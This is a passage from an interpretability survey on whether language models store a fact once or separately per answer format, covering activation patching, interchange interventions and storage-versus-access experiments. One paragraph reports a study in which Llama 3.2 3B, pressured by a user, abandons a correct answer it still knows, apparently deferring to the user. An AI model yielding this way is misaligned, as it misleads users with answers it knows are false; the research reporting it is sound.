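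They also separated the direction from the value along it by inserting values from color prompts along the materials task's own direction. This closed 68% of the gap. The model seems to represent the same variable along a different axis in each task, as with the private coordinates in the worked example. But average values for high and low authority worked about as well as values from individual prompts, so this is evidence only for a shared distinction between high and low. An authority cue is also very different from a stored fact.

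A causal effect can also be misleading. When Shih and colleagues exchanged two coordinates per layer on new color facts, the average effect rose from 33% to 69% of the original gap. But coordinates they built from data with shuffled authority labels did at least as well in all 99 attempts. So exchanging part of a hidden state can greatly change a model's answer even when the researcher chose that part without correct information about the variable it is supposed to carry.

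## Can the internal state behind one answer be swapped into the other?

Swapping part of the internal state can change an answer even when that part was chosen using shuffled labels, so a changed answer is not enough to meet the interchange standard. The researcher must also predict which answer the swap will produce by combining the fact from one prompt with the rule of the other prompt's format.

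The idea comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple program correctly describes the causes at work in a more complicated system. Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied it to neural networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). To use it here, let $R$ be the capital that the model retrieves, $C$ the city named in a true/false statement, and $Y$ the answer. One hypothesis about the two formats is

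$$Y_{\text{open}} = R \qquad\qquad Y_{\text{true/false}} = \begin{cases}\text{True} & \text{if } R = C\\ \text{False} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

To test this hypothesis, a researcher picks a part of the hidden state that might play the role of $R$, runs the model on two prompts, and copies that part from one run (the donor) into the other (the recipient). The model should then give the same answer as the little program does when its $R$ is replaced with the donor's. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention and measure success by the share of prompt pairs for which the model and the program agree.

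The copied part can be a whole hidden state, but a whole state usually holds a good deal besides $R$. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced a way to look for a smaller part, called distributed alignment search. It uses training to find a set of directions such that exchanging only the components along them produces the predicted answers:

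$$h' = h_{\text{recipient}} + P\,(h_{\text{donor}} - h_{\text{recipient}})$$

Here $P$ is the projection onto the learned directions. If $P$ keeps everything, this is ordinary patching.

### What should happen to "The capital of Italy is Rome"?

Let the donor be "What is the capital of France?" and the recipient "The capital of Italy is Rome. True or false?", which the model would normally answer with "True". If the exchanged part carries the retrieved capital in both formats, the model now compares Paris with Rome and should answer "False". If it answers "Paris", the patch has carried over a finished answer, and the true/false rule has had nothing to work on. (In multiple choice, the prediction would be the letter beside Paris, if Paris is among the options.)

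A model might also answer "False" if the patch merely damaged its memory of Italy. The recipient "The capital of Italy is Paris" is better for ruling this out, because there the patch should turn a "False" into a "True". Damage is unlikely to make a model accept a false statement about Italy only when the donor matches that statement.

| Statement in the recipient | Capital in the donor | If the patch carries the capital | If it carries the finished answer | If it only causes a "False" |
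|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Italy is Rome | Paris | False | Paris | False |
| The capital of Italy is Paris | Paris | True | Paris | False |
| The capital of Italy is Paris | Tokyo | False | Tokyo | False |
| The capital of Italy is Rome | Rome | True | Rome | False |

A single accuracy figure can hide this problem. Suppose a researcher uses 50 countries, makes half of the statements true and half false, and draws each donor at random from the other 49 countries. For a true statement, the predicted answer is always "False". For a false one, it is "True" only if the donor's capital is the city in the statement, which is 1 case in 49. A patch that always makes the model answer "False" would agree with the program about 99% of the time. The cases where the answer should become "True" therefore need a separate accuracy figure.

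The exchange should also work in the other direction. The donor could be "The capital of Italy is Milan. True or false?" and the recipient "What is the capital of France?" The patched model should then answer "Rome". As with answer probes, the donor statement has to be false so that the correct answer doesn't appear in the prompt. If the model answers "Milan", the patch has only carried over a word from the prompt.

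A patch that works in one direction may fail in the other. A model that relies on the familiarity shortcut for true/false checks might still use a capital that a researcher inserts, in which case the patch from the open question would work. The reverse patch would fail because such a check never produces a capital to copy.

Two further controls change what is inserted. One uses a random change of the same size, to measure how often any disturbance that large would produce the predicted answer. The other uses the state from a question with the same answer but about a different fact, such as "In which city is the Louvre?", to test whether the original state carries anything about France's capital beyond the word or idea "Paris". Even with all these controls, the original state might hold only "France", with later layers looking up the capital.

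None of the experiments below runs exactly this test, but several come close to it from different sides.

### Moving a concept into another language

Translation is a simple case of applying two rules to the same content. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B pairs of word-translation prompts. In one pair, the donor prompt asked for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the recipient prompt asked for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". They copied the hidden state at the last token from donor to recipient, one layer at a time, across 200 such pairs.

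| Layer of the patch | Typical answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

The counterpart of "False" in the France–Italy test would be "book" in Chinese, which combines the donor's content with the recipient's rule, but this isn't the typical answer at any layer. The model seems to determine the output language before the concept, so once the last token's state contains the concept, it also contains the language, and copying the state copies both.

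Dumas and colleagues got the missing combination by patching a different token. They copied the donor's hidden states at the last token of the word to be translated, from a given layer upward. When they started anywhere from layer 0 to layer 15, the model gave the donor's concept in the recipient's language. So the same model can pass or fail an interchange test on the same prompts, depending on which token the researcher patches.

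They then tested whether the copied states represent a concept independently of language. Patching in an average of the states from several languages improved the translations. If each language had its own version of "book", they reasoned, the average should have been an incoherent mixture that the model couldn't use. The improvement also held in six other models, from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 2 70B, and the model could write a definition from an averaged state.

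Averaging over languages favors whatever they share, just as training a probe on several formats does. But if the average includes the recipient's own language, it still contains a weakened copy of the language-specific version, and the model might be using that copy. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) avoids this problem in a study of functions expressed in eight languages. To change the function in one language, it averages over the other seven, and it compares the result with a random change of the same length. A change counts as a success only if it passes three separate tests of the new function and a check on the language. The same design would suit answer formats, with the open question's state averaged over every format except the recipient's.

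Factual recall may differ from translation because the word to be translated is in the prompt, whereas the capital of France has to come from the weights. Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues (2025) studied factual recall in multilingual models and also found that content and language enter the state at different layers, but in the opposite order. If the fact comes first, the last token's state should hold the retrieved fact but not yet the language at some layers. Patching the state there should produce the donor's fact in the recipient's language, without having to patch a different token. Changing the language is still a mild change of format, though, since both answers name the same thing.

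### Continents as nouns, adjectives and codes

Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, ran a test closer to the France–Italy one, using stored facts. Each prompt lists two countries, such as Kenya and China, and the model has to give the continent of one of them. The correct answer for Kenya is "Africa", "African" or a made-up word like "dax", depending on the format. The made-up-word prompts include a code (Africa = dax, Asia = wug, Europe = blicket) but not Kenya's location, so the model has to retrieve that fact and then apply the code.

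The researchers tested three small instruction-tuned models, Qwen-2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B. In each model, they averaged the hidden states at the end of two noun questions per continent to get reference points for Africa, Asia and Europe. They then added the difference between two of these points to the hidden state for a question in another format, without refitting anything for that format. For example, for a Kenya question paired with China, they added the Asia point minus the Africa point.

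They measured the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the paired answer, averaged over tokens, and recorded how much the step reduced this margin. They then subtracted the largest average reduction from any of eight random steps of the same length. A transfer passed if the result was positive in both validation sets, which had six questions each, and at least two of the three country pairs in each set moved in the intended direction.

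| | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift for adjectives, beyond random steps | 15.72 | 19.78 | 46.09 |
| Codes that the model could use | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Usable codes that passed | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Nouns and adjectives passed in all three models, and the shifts were large. If each answer is a single token, a shift of 15.72 multiplies the odds of "Asian" against "African" by more than six million. But only one of the eleven usable codes passed. Wei and colleagues conclude that nouns and adjectives share a component, but that it isn't a representation of the continent that works for every kind of output.

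The result may only reflect similar output vectors for related words, because they added the step so late, at layer 34 of 36 in Qwen, 33 of 34 in Gemma, and 28 of 28 in Llama. After its last layer, Llama only rescales the state and compares it with each token's output vector, so it can't apply a rule for forming adjectives to the inserted content. If the step from "Africa" to "Asia" favors "Asian" over "African" there, it must be because the output vectors of "Asia" and "Asian" are similar. In Qwen and Gemma, only one or two layers remain to do anything else.

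This would also explain why the codes failed. There is no reason for the output vector of "wug" to resemble that of "Asia", and by layer 34 the model has presumably finished converting the continent into its code, so a step toward Asia comes too late to be converted. The failure is therefore weak evidence that code answers draw on a different representation of the continent, and the success with adjectives is weak evidence that adjective answers draw on the same one.

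A step at an earlier layer would be more informative, and it seems possible. In separate tests on noun questions, removing the continent component hurt the answer as early as layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Gemma. If a step at those layers changed the answer from "dax" to "wug", the model would have had to apply the prompt's code to content from a noun question, as the interchange standard requires.

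The experiment has other limits. It covers only three continents, compares two candidate answers instead of letting the model write freely, and transfers states only from nouns to the other formats. Six country pairs are also very few for a test that counts any positive shift as a success.

### Different facts with the same answer

If late states mostly reflect the coming answer, questions about unrelated facts should produce similar late states when they have the same answer. Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, found this in four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The 2,256 questions had only 62 possible answers, all countries, cities, languages or sports. For each answer and layer, Rana averaged the states at the end of every question the model had answered that way, and called the average a centroid.

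A country's centroid was nearly the same whether the questions were about people's citizenship, the location of towns or the origin of films. In Llama-3.1-8B, at 90% of the model's depth, centroids built from one kind of question identified the model's answer to the other kinds 91% of the time, compared with 94% for centroids built from all kinds together.

Rana also used the centroids to change answers. For a question that the model got wrong, the state was moved by the difference between two centroids:

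$$h' = h + (c_{\text{right}} - c_{\text{given}})$$

At 90% depth, moving the state to the correct centroid produced the right answer for 83–97% of the questions, depending on the model. Random moves of the same length changed the reply in 14–34% of cases but gave the right answer in only 2–4%. This check is important because the moves are large, at 42–49% of the state's length. Before the layer at which answers become readable (47–71% of the way through the model), moving the state to the correct centroid fixed at most 1% of the wrong answers.

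In the France–Italy test, a state from a late layer of "In which city is the Louvre?" would probably work about as well as one from "What is the capital of France?". If the swap works at that depth, it shows that the two formats represent Paris in the same way, which is compatible with the separate encodings that Elhelo and colleagues describe.

Patching the state earlier may not solve this. Before the model retrieves "Paris", its state may differ between a question about the Louvre and one about the capital of France, but perhaps only in what the model is about to look up. It isn't clear that the state at any layer contains the whole fact, including France, Paris and the relation between them.

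Rana's centroids might also reflect only a plan to say a certain word. As a partial check, Rana removed the output directions of all 62 answers from the states and rebuilt the centroids, which still identified the answer 94% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B. The centroids are therefore more than the output vector of a word, but they could still reflect a plan to say it. As Rana says, a plan that forms in the middle of the network need not lie along the output directions.

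A true/false question could help show whether the step from the Rome centroid to the Paris centroid carries a plan to say "Paris" or information the model can use to judge a statement. One could add this step to the model's internal state while it reads "The capital of Italy is Rome. True or false?". A plan to say "Paris" should make the model more likely to answer "Paris", while usable information should make it more likely to answer "False". The centroids for 16 cities already exist, so the experiment would take little work.

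### Several questions for one changed state

Another way to find out what an internal state carries is to change it once and then ask the model several questions. Dai and Fan (2026) did this with Gemma-4-26b in one experiment in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, a paper mainly about how far models can count. Their story puts three to five objects in named places and then swaps the contents of two places, twice.

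The donor story differed from the recipient only in the first swap. The line describing the second swap, about a dozen tokens long, was identical in both. The researchers copied the donor's states at that line into the recipient, from layer 8 upward. They restored the recipient's states at every earlier token and left its text unchanged. Any change in where the model placed the objects had to come from what it had computed by the time it read the second swap.

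Then they asked four kinds of question:

- **Where is an object whose place differs between the two stories?** The model gave the donor's answer in 28–59% of cases.
- **Where is an object whose place is the same in both?** It stayed put in at least 45 of every 48 cases.
- **Which places did the first swap involve?** The model always reported the recipient's text correctly.
- **Where is an object if the prompt states all the current places?** The model was right in 36 to 44 of 48 cases, compared with 48 of 48 without the patch.

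Dai and Fan included the third question because an earlier version of the experiment had failed it. In that version, the stories differed in the last swap, and the patch covered the line describing it. All 144 changed objects moved to the donor's place, but when Dai and Fan asked what the last swap had been, the model reported the donor's swap every time. They discarded the design because the patch had replaced the model's reading of the text, which the location question alone would not have revealed.

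The 28–59% from the better design overstates the patch's effect. When the researchers wrote the recipient's own states back in as a control, the model still gave the donor's location in 13–39% of cases, presumably because its ordinary mistakes sometimes coincide with the donor's story. Compared with this control, the patch raised the rate by 40 percentage points in the best condition (56% against 16%) and by 8 points in the worst (47% against 39%). When the model could reason before answering, it went back over the story and undid the patch in 38 of 39 cases.

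All of this concerns one model, and the locations are written in the story, so the model never has to recall a fact from training. But the same design would work for recalled facts. A researcher could begin every prompt with "Consider the capital of France", patch in the states from "Consider the capital of Italy", and then continue with an open question, a multiple-choice question or a true/false check. Because every format would share the same patched beginning, the researcher wouldn't have to match tokens across formats. Asking which country the prompt mentioned would show whether the patch had simply replaced "France" with "Italy".

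Wei and colleagues found a related result for stored facts, though they tested only one answer format. Their prompts named two countries and asked the base version of Qwen2.5-3B for the capital of one of them. They edited the state at layer 26 so that the model picked the other country, then continued from that edited state in two ways, changing only the part that selects a country. The two continuations gave the two different capitals and met all the other criteria in 60–77% of cases, depending on the layer and the set of questions. So a single state can hold two retrieved capitals in usable form. None of the three instruction-tuned models reached this stage of the test, so it's unclear how common this is.

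### When one position is not enough

Failed swaps can also mislead. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B five worked examples of a simple task, such as writing a word in capitals or repeating it, followed by a new word. A classifier given the hidden state at the last token of the examples could tell with 100% accuracy which of eight tasks the model was doing. But replacing this state with the average state from another task never made the model switch tasks, at any of the 28 layers.

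When Cheng and Zhang set the state to zero at layer 14, it did no harm either. The information seems to be spread over the examples, so the others make up for the loss of one. When they replaced the states at all the example tokens at once, at layer 8, the model switched from repeating words to capitalizing them in 96% of cases. Replacing only the states at the example outputs caused the switch in 94% of cases, and replacing only those at the inputs never did.

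That pair of tasks had one of the highest success rates. Across all 56 pairs, replacing the example outputs worked 16.7% of the time on average, and only seven pairs reached 50%. Small differences in output format seemed to matter a lot. Nothing transferred from writing a word in capitals to writing it in capitals with a period after it, or from giving a word's length as "5" to giving it as "five". Cheng and Zhang infer that the states carry a template for the output rather than an abstract task.

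The classifier's perfect score is less surprising than it sounds, because the last token of an example is part of its output, and the task can be recognized from surface features such as capital letters or digits. The study examined tasks that the model picks up from the prompt, and stored facts may behave differently. For the France–Italy test, it is mainly useful as a practical caution that a failed swap at one token can't show that two formats have different states for the capital.

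Dai and Fan found something similar with counting. In gpt-oss-20b, copying the states of the last eight items in a row carried over the donor's count, and the model gave exactly the predicted total in 10 of 13 new cases. Copying the states of only one, two or four items carried over nothing.

A swap can also fail because it replaces the wrong part of the right state. In all six models Dai and Fan tested, a linear readout could recover the count from the last token's state. But patching in only the component along that readout never transferred the answer, while patching in everything except that component worked as well as patching in the whole state, succeeding in all 20 trials per model at the last layer. A researcher who tested only the readout direction would have wrongly concluded that the state at this token doesn't determine the answer.

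### Patches that open an unused route

The opposite error is an exchange that succeeds through a route the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023) described how this can happen in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*. Here is a small version with two coordinates, $(a, b)$:

- $a$ is 1 when the capital is Paris and −1 when it is Rome, but no later layer reads it.
- $b$ is 0 in every ordinary prompt. Later layers do read it, and would favor "Paris" if it were positive.

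Neither coordinate affects the model's answers, which it computes another way. The donor's state is $(1, 0)$ and the recipient's is $(-1, 0)$.

| What the researcher exchanges | Recipient's state afterward | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only $a$ | (1, 0) | none |
| Only $b$ | (−1, 0) | none |
| Both coordinates | (1, 0) | none |
| The component along (1, 1) | (0, 1) | moves toward "Paris" |

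The diagonal direction works because swapping along it adds half of the difference in $a$ to $b$. Distributed alignment search looks for directions that give the predicted answer, so it can find this one, and the researcher will conclude that the direction carries the capital. Makelov and colleagues report the effect in real models on two tasks, one of which is factual recall.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al.* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues argue that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They attribute the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The objection to the definition is somewhat convincing, because almost any direction in a large network will include some component that the next layer ignores, so finding one isn't enough to dismiss a result.

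The example still suggests a useful check, because swapping one direction had an effect even though swapping both coordinates had none. If swapping a direction changes the answer much more than swapping the entire state at the same token, the swap is probably adding something that the model doesn't do by itself. This check works only between questions in the same format, such as two open questions about France and Italy, because a whole state from another format also carries information about that format. A direction should pass the check within one format before anyone uses it to compare formats.

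### How much translation is allowed?

So far, the exchange has copied numbers unchanged from one format to another, which may be too strict a test. Shih and colleagues found signs that a model can keep the same variable on a different axis in each task. If a model does this with capitals in open questions and true/false checks, a direct copy will fail even though each format has a usable state for Paris. One could then learn a translation from the open question's state for Paris to the true/false check's, and use it to exchange states.

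A swap can succeed only because the map used to translate the internal states is very flexible. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if the maps between them can be arbitrarily complex. In their experiments with flexible enough maps, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange accuracy on predicting which of two people in a sentence receives something, even though these models can't do that task.

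A cross-format test therefore has to limit in advance how the internal state may be translated between formats. The strictest test allows no translation. A reasonable next step is to allow a rotation or another linear map, fitted on some countries and tested on others. The more freedom a researcher allows, the less a successful swap shows about the model. Fitting the same kind of translation to an untrained copy of the network would give a baseline. If the swap works there too, its success in the trained model is not evidence that the two formats share a state.

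## Could the fact be shared while access to it depends on the format?

A model can give inconsistent answers even when it stores a fact only once, so low overlap, clean masks and failed swaps don't necessarily show that it stores the fact once per format. In the two-threshold example from the first section, the model stored the fact once, and access depended on the fact's strength. Access could also depend on whether the model has learned to treat a certain kind of prompt as a request for the fact, regardless of the fact's strength.

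Accuracy alone can't separate storage from access. If the model has stored a fact with probability $s$, and a given format retrieves a stored fact with probability $a$, the share of right answers is

$$p = s \times a$$

A model that answers half of its questions correctly may have stored all the facts but failed to retrieve half of them, or it may have stored only half. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) makes this point about facts that a model reads in its prompt, but it applies equally to facts stored in the weights. To distinguish a storage failure from a retrieval failure, a researcher has to hold storage fixed and vary access.

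### The same facts after different practice

Jang and colleagues did this with fictional pairs of countries and capitals, mostly in Pythia-410M, a very small model. They trained two versions in two stages. In the practice stage, one version was trained on 1,000 pairs written only as statements ("The capital of A is B."). The other was trained on the same pairs in five formats, including "Capital of A: B." and a question followed by its answer. In the learning stage, both versions received identical training on 1,000 new pairs, all written as statements. The researchers then tested both versions on 300 of the new pairs. The statement is the only test format below that appeared in either version's training.

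| Prompt about a new country X | Practiced on statements only | Practiced on five formats |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| "The capital of X:" | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| "X capital:" | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| "X's capital is" | 3.9% | 16.5% |

Both versions learned the new capitals almost perfectly and gave the right answer nearly the same probability after a statement. So weaker learning of the facts doesn't explain why the statement-only version failed on the list prompt ("- Capital of X:"). Even when trained four times as long on the new facts, it still had zero accuracy on that prompt in all eight runs.

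The practice facts didn't have to be true. When Jang and colleagues gave every country in the practice stage another country's capital, the model later retrieved 63.9% of the new capitals through the list prompt. It retrieved 90.0% of them when it practiced on currencies instead. So what the model gained from practice can't have been information about the new capitals.

The last two rows of the table show that the benefit was fairly narrow. The wording just before the answer mattered most. Changing only the end of the list prompt, from "- Capital of X:" to "- Capital of X is", raised the statement-only version from 0% to 94.8%.

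### A trigger that carries no fact

In the statement-only version, Jang and colleagues then replaced the hidden state at the last token of the list prompt with the one from the statement prompt about the same country. At layer 4 of 24, this raised accuracy on the list prompt from 0% to 96.3%. The reverse swap cut accuracy on the statement prompt from 99.7% to 2.3%.

Swapping in a state from a prompt about a different country worked almost as well (95.1%), as did states from prompts about currencies (94.6%) and populations (92.8%). In each case the model gave the capital of the country in the recipient prompt. Random states of the same size restored nothing. The donor state therefore triggered the model to retrieve a capital it had already stored, rather than supplying the capital itself.

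At the bottom of the network, the swap amounts to replacing the colon with "is", so it unsurprisingly works there. Higher up, the state carries more than the last word. A state from "The weather today is" restored 73.4% of the answers at layer 4 but only about 2% at layer 6, where states from prompts about other countries still restored at least 70%. By layer 6, the state may indicate that the prompt asks for a property of something named earlier.

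A single direction accounts for most of the effect. Jang and colleagues subtracted the state for "The value of X:" from the state for "The value of X is", so the difference contains nothing about capitals. Adding it to the state for the list prompt raised accuracy from 0% to 92.1%. A direction taken from the birth-year experiments raised it to 91.0%. The direction seems less essential in Qwen2.5-1.5B. That model answered 60.3% of the list prompts correctly after training only on statements, and removing the direction from the vector that restores retrieval still left accuracy at 94.4%.

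This makes the swaps in the previous section harder to interpret. If both prompts ask about the same country, a successful swap may show only that the two formats respond to the same trigger. A swap can show shared content only if the donor prompt asks about a different country, as in the France–Italy test.

### Changing the state while the model learns

In another experiment, Jang and colleagues changed the model's state only during training. The training text was still "The capital of X is Y." At layer 4, just before the capital, they shifted the state toward the one another format would have produced. For each line, they picked the list, key-value or question format at random, or made no shift. They then tested the model without shifts on "The capital of X:", a format they had not used to construct the shifts.

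| Model | No shift | Random shift | Shift toward other formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 2.4% | 10.0% | 94.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 26.6% | 33.2% | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.2% | 72.2% | 99.3% |

So the state in which a model learns a fact affects which prompts can retrieve it later. This is close to Tulving and Thomson's principle of encoding specificity, and it means that storage and access aren't entirely separate. During ordinary training, the model may learn to produce Y only when it has read about X *and* is in the state that a statement produces. Shifting the state during training would make the link between X and Y depend less on that state.

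Each new fact appeared about eleven times during learning, so two or three times with each kind of shift. The model might instead have learned several links, one for each state, which would be closer to separate copies than to one copy with wider access. The experiment shows that the state during learning matters, but not how many links the model formed.

The findings are also limited to four models with between 410 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and most of the detailed results concern invented capitals in the smallest one. All the formats end in the same word, and none requires a letter or a true-or-false judgment, so they differ much less than an open question and a multiple-choice one do. Jang and colleagues note that larger models and instruction tuning may change how much the practice matters.

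### What would the four standards report?

Suppose a researcher who knew nothing about the training compared the statement prompt with the list prompt in the statement-only version. The interchange results below follow from the published swaps, and the other results are predictions.

| Standard | Likely verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shared parts | separate | The list prompt gives a wrong answer, which other components help to write |
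| Common readout, at the last token | separate | Late states should contain the capital only after the statement prompt |
| Interchange, same country in both prompts | shared | The swap restores the right answer |
| Interchange, different countries | separate | The model doesn't give the donor's capital |
| Joint change | separate | The list answer is wrong both before and after an edit made through statements |

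Most of these tests would indicate separate knowledge, even though the model learned each capital in only one format and the list prompt can retrieve it after an intervention that contains no information about capitals. The two prompts do lead to different internal states, but a researcher who took the test results as evidence of two stores would be wrong about this model.

Elhelo and colleagues avoided this problem by using only facts that the model could retrieve in every format, so blocked access of this kind can't explain their masks. The masks also couldn't have worked by switching off a trigger like the one Jang and colleagues found, since that trigger serves many facts and the masks left other facts almost untouched. The access account therefore explains some inconsistent answers well, but not the separation found using the masks.

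### Facts that larger models store but do not recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to measure how often access fails for real facts in large models. They used only the models' answers, testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as *encoded* if the model can supply it in something like its original setting, where it sees the passage up to the missing name and either completes it or answers a question placed at the end. They count a fact as *known* if the model can answer four questions without the passage, two in each direction. For Oasis, the questions in one direction ask where the band played its first gig, and those in the other ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The model answers each question eight times and passes if most of the gradable answers are right.

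GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, which newer models have since overtaken, encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without reasoning first. The gap was wider for rare facts. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited. Without reasoning first, it recalled 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most visited.

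Part of this gap comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks, but as known only if it passes all four questions. If the model passed each task and question independently 90% of the time, $1 - 0.1^2 = 99\%$ of facts would count as encoded and only $0.9^4 \approx 66\%$ as known, even with no difference in access. Real results for one fact won't be independent, so this example exaggerates the problem. Still, the gap doesn't measure the share of facts that the model stores but can't access.

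The comparison with multiple choice bears more directly on format. Most of the models did worse on reverse questions when they had to produce the answer. GPT-5, for example, recalled 82.9% of encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. In multiple choice, reverse questions were no harder, and for nine models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions and fail only to recall it, but the multiple-choice results may not show this. When "Oasis" appears among the options, a model could retrieve where Oasis first played and match that to the club in the question, which requires only the original direction. It can't do this with the open question, because "Oasis" isn't in it.

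The passage test has a similar ambiguity. A model that completes a Wikipedia passage has stored something, but it may be a piece of text that the model can retrieve only when given similar text. We can't tell from the behavioral data whether the model has one fact that is hard to access from questions, or a copy for running prose and no copy for questions.

When they reasoned before answering, models optimized for reasoning recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts they hadn't recalled directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts that weren't encoded. This fits the idea that reasoning helps a model reach stored facts. But facts that aren't encoded are probably also harder in other ways, and a model that reasons can write its own passage, which turns the question into a more familiar format.

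*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) separated some of these effects. The researchers used three models whose reasoning can be turned on or off, and sampled up to 100 answers to each of 2,000 mostly simple factual questions. Even with 100 attempts, the models found the right answer to more questions with reasoning on. In Gemini-2.5-Flash, the researchers then replaced the reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy was higher with this filler than without reasoning, rising from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other.

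The filler contains no facts, so the answers that the model could give only with filler must have come from its weights. The filler also can't restate the question in another format, as ordinary reasoning might when it recovers answers after ablation. But the extra computation could still use components that the model normally uses for other formats. The result therefore supports the idea that access to a fact can be limited, but it doesn't show that there is only one store of the fact.

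The content of the reasoning helped as well. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model had recalled while reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest with reasoning turned off. The model did considerably better with these facts than with filler of similar length. In one case, it couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal until it had a list of the earlier ones. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that, by default, reasoning models don't reason as well as they could to recall facts, and that reinforcement learning can improve this reasoning.

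### A hint that is too small to be the answer

Another way to test access is to give the model a hint. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models only the first token of the right answer and let them continue (*On the Tip of the Tongue*). In English, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on questions whose answers had at least two tokens.

A first token also gives the model a hint. A model told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" could guess Paris without knowing the fact. So the researchers paired questions with the same type of answer and tested each question with the first token of its own answer and with that of its partner's. They included only errors and other cases in which the right start wasn't among the model's likely candidates, and compared starts to which the model had assigned about equal probability. In four models, confidence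 in the continuation was higher after the right start in 60–67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

For a rough estimate, suppose the model always favors the right start when it has stored the fact and otherwise favors either start equally often. If it has stored a share $k$ of the facts, it will favor the right start in $k + (1-k)/2$ of cases. Rates of 60% and 67% then imply that $k$ is about a fifth and a third, respectively. The rest of the hint's effect on these questions could come from information in the hint or from luck. Even these estimates may be too high, since a model that has stored only that a person was French might favor a French-sounding start.

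Sok and colleagues also found that models rarely produce the right start without help. Llama-3.1 8B usually continued with more confidence after its own wrong start than after the right one. In these cases, a competing answer seems to block the right one.

The rest of a conversation can have a similar effect. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, retested Llama 3.2 3B on 46 questions it had answered correctly in two wordings before a user pressured it into accepting a false answer. With the whole conversation in context, it answered 16 correctly. With only the original question and a neutral acknowledgment in context, it answered 42 correctly, so the facts were evidently still available. The corresponding differences in the Qwen and DeepSeek models tested were not statistically reliable. The study varies the conversation, not the answer format. The model may also have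 retrieved the right answer and then deferred to the user. Dutta and colleagues note that identifying an internal representation of the fact would take separate evidence.

### Does practice in several formats close the gap?

If the main problem is access, training a model on a format should help it answer questions in that format about facts the training didn't mention. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this on exam questions in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*. They rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true/false checks, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, with three paraphrases each, and kept the test questions out of the training set. A model counted as solving a question in a format if it got at least two of the three paraphrases right. The table shows the results for GLM4-9B, with the last row calculated from the published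 figures.

| | No extra training | Multiple choice only | All four formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in at least one format | 76.7% | 81.6% | 92.2% |
| Solved in all four | 12.1% | 12.1% | 19.6% |
| Solved in all four, out of those solved in at least one | 15.8% | 14.8% | 21.3% |
| Solved in all four, out of those solved in fill-in-the-blank | 49% | 53% | 60% |

Training on four formats narrowed the gap, but most of it remained. Extra multiple-choice training made the model better at multiple choice but no more consistent. That training used only about half as many examples as the four-format training, but when Liu and colleagues matched the number of examples by rewriting only 30% of the questions, the share solved in all four formats still rose to 17–18%.

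The figures of 15.8% and 21.3% make the models look more inconsistent than they probably are. A model that guesses will get at least two of the three true/false checks right half the time. With four-option multiple choice as well, it has about a 58% chance of "solving" at least one format by guessing. The last row may be a better guide because fill-in-the-blank answers are much harder to guess. It shows a smaller gap, though the improvement is still far from complete.

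Larger models were more consistent even without extra training. GLM4-32B solved 28.9% of its solvable questions in all four formats without the training and 33.3% with it. The remaining gap is only weak evidence for missing copies, because the training was a single pass at a low learning rate and many questions require reasoning as well as recall.

### Blocked access or a missing copy?

Two descriptions fit the list prompt's failure in the statement-only version. The prompt may be unable to reach the only copy of the capital, or the model may keep a separate store for lists that is empty. Adding the "is" direction doesn't show which description is right, because it may send the list prompt to the store for statements. For a format that fails, the two descriptions predict nearly the same thing.

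Once the model can answer in the list format, we can test whether the two formats share a store or use separate copies. The version trained on five formats learned the new capitals only from statements, yet it can retrieve them from the list prompt without any intervention. Its training may have written each capital into one place that both prompts use, or into two places. A mask in the style of Elhelo and colleagues could test this, provided that the mask's training doesn't penalize harm to the other format. If a mask that stops the model from giving a capital in the statement prompt also stops it in the list prompt, and other capitals survive, the two formats probably share a store. If the list prompt still works, the model has another copy that the list prompt can use.

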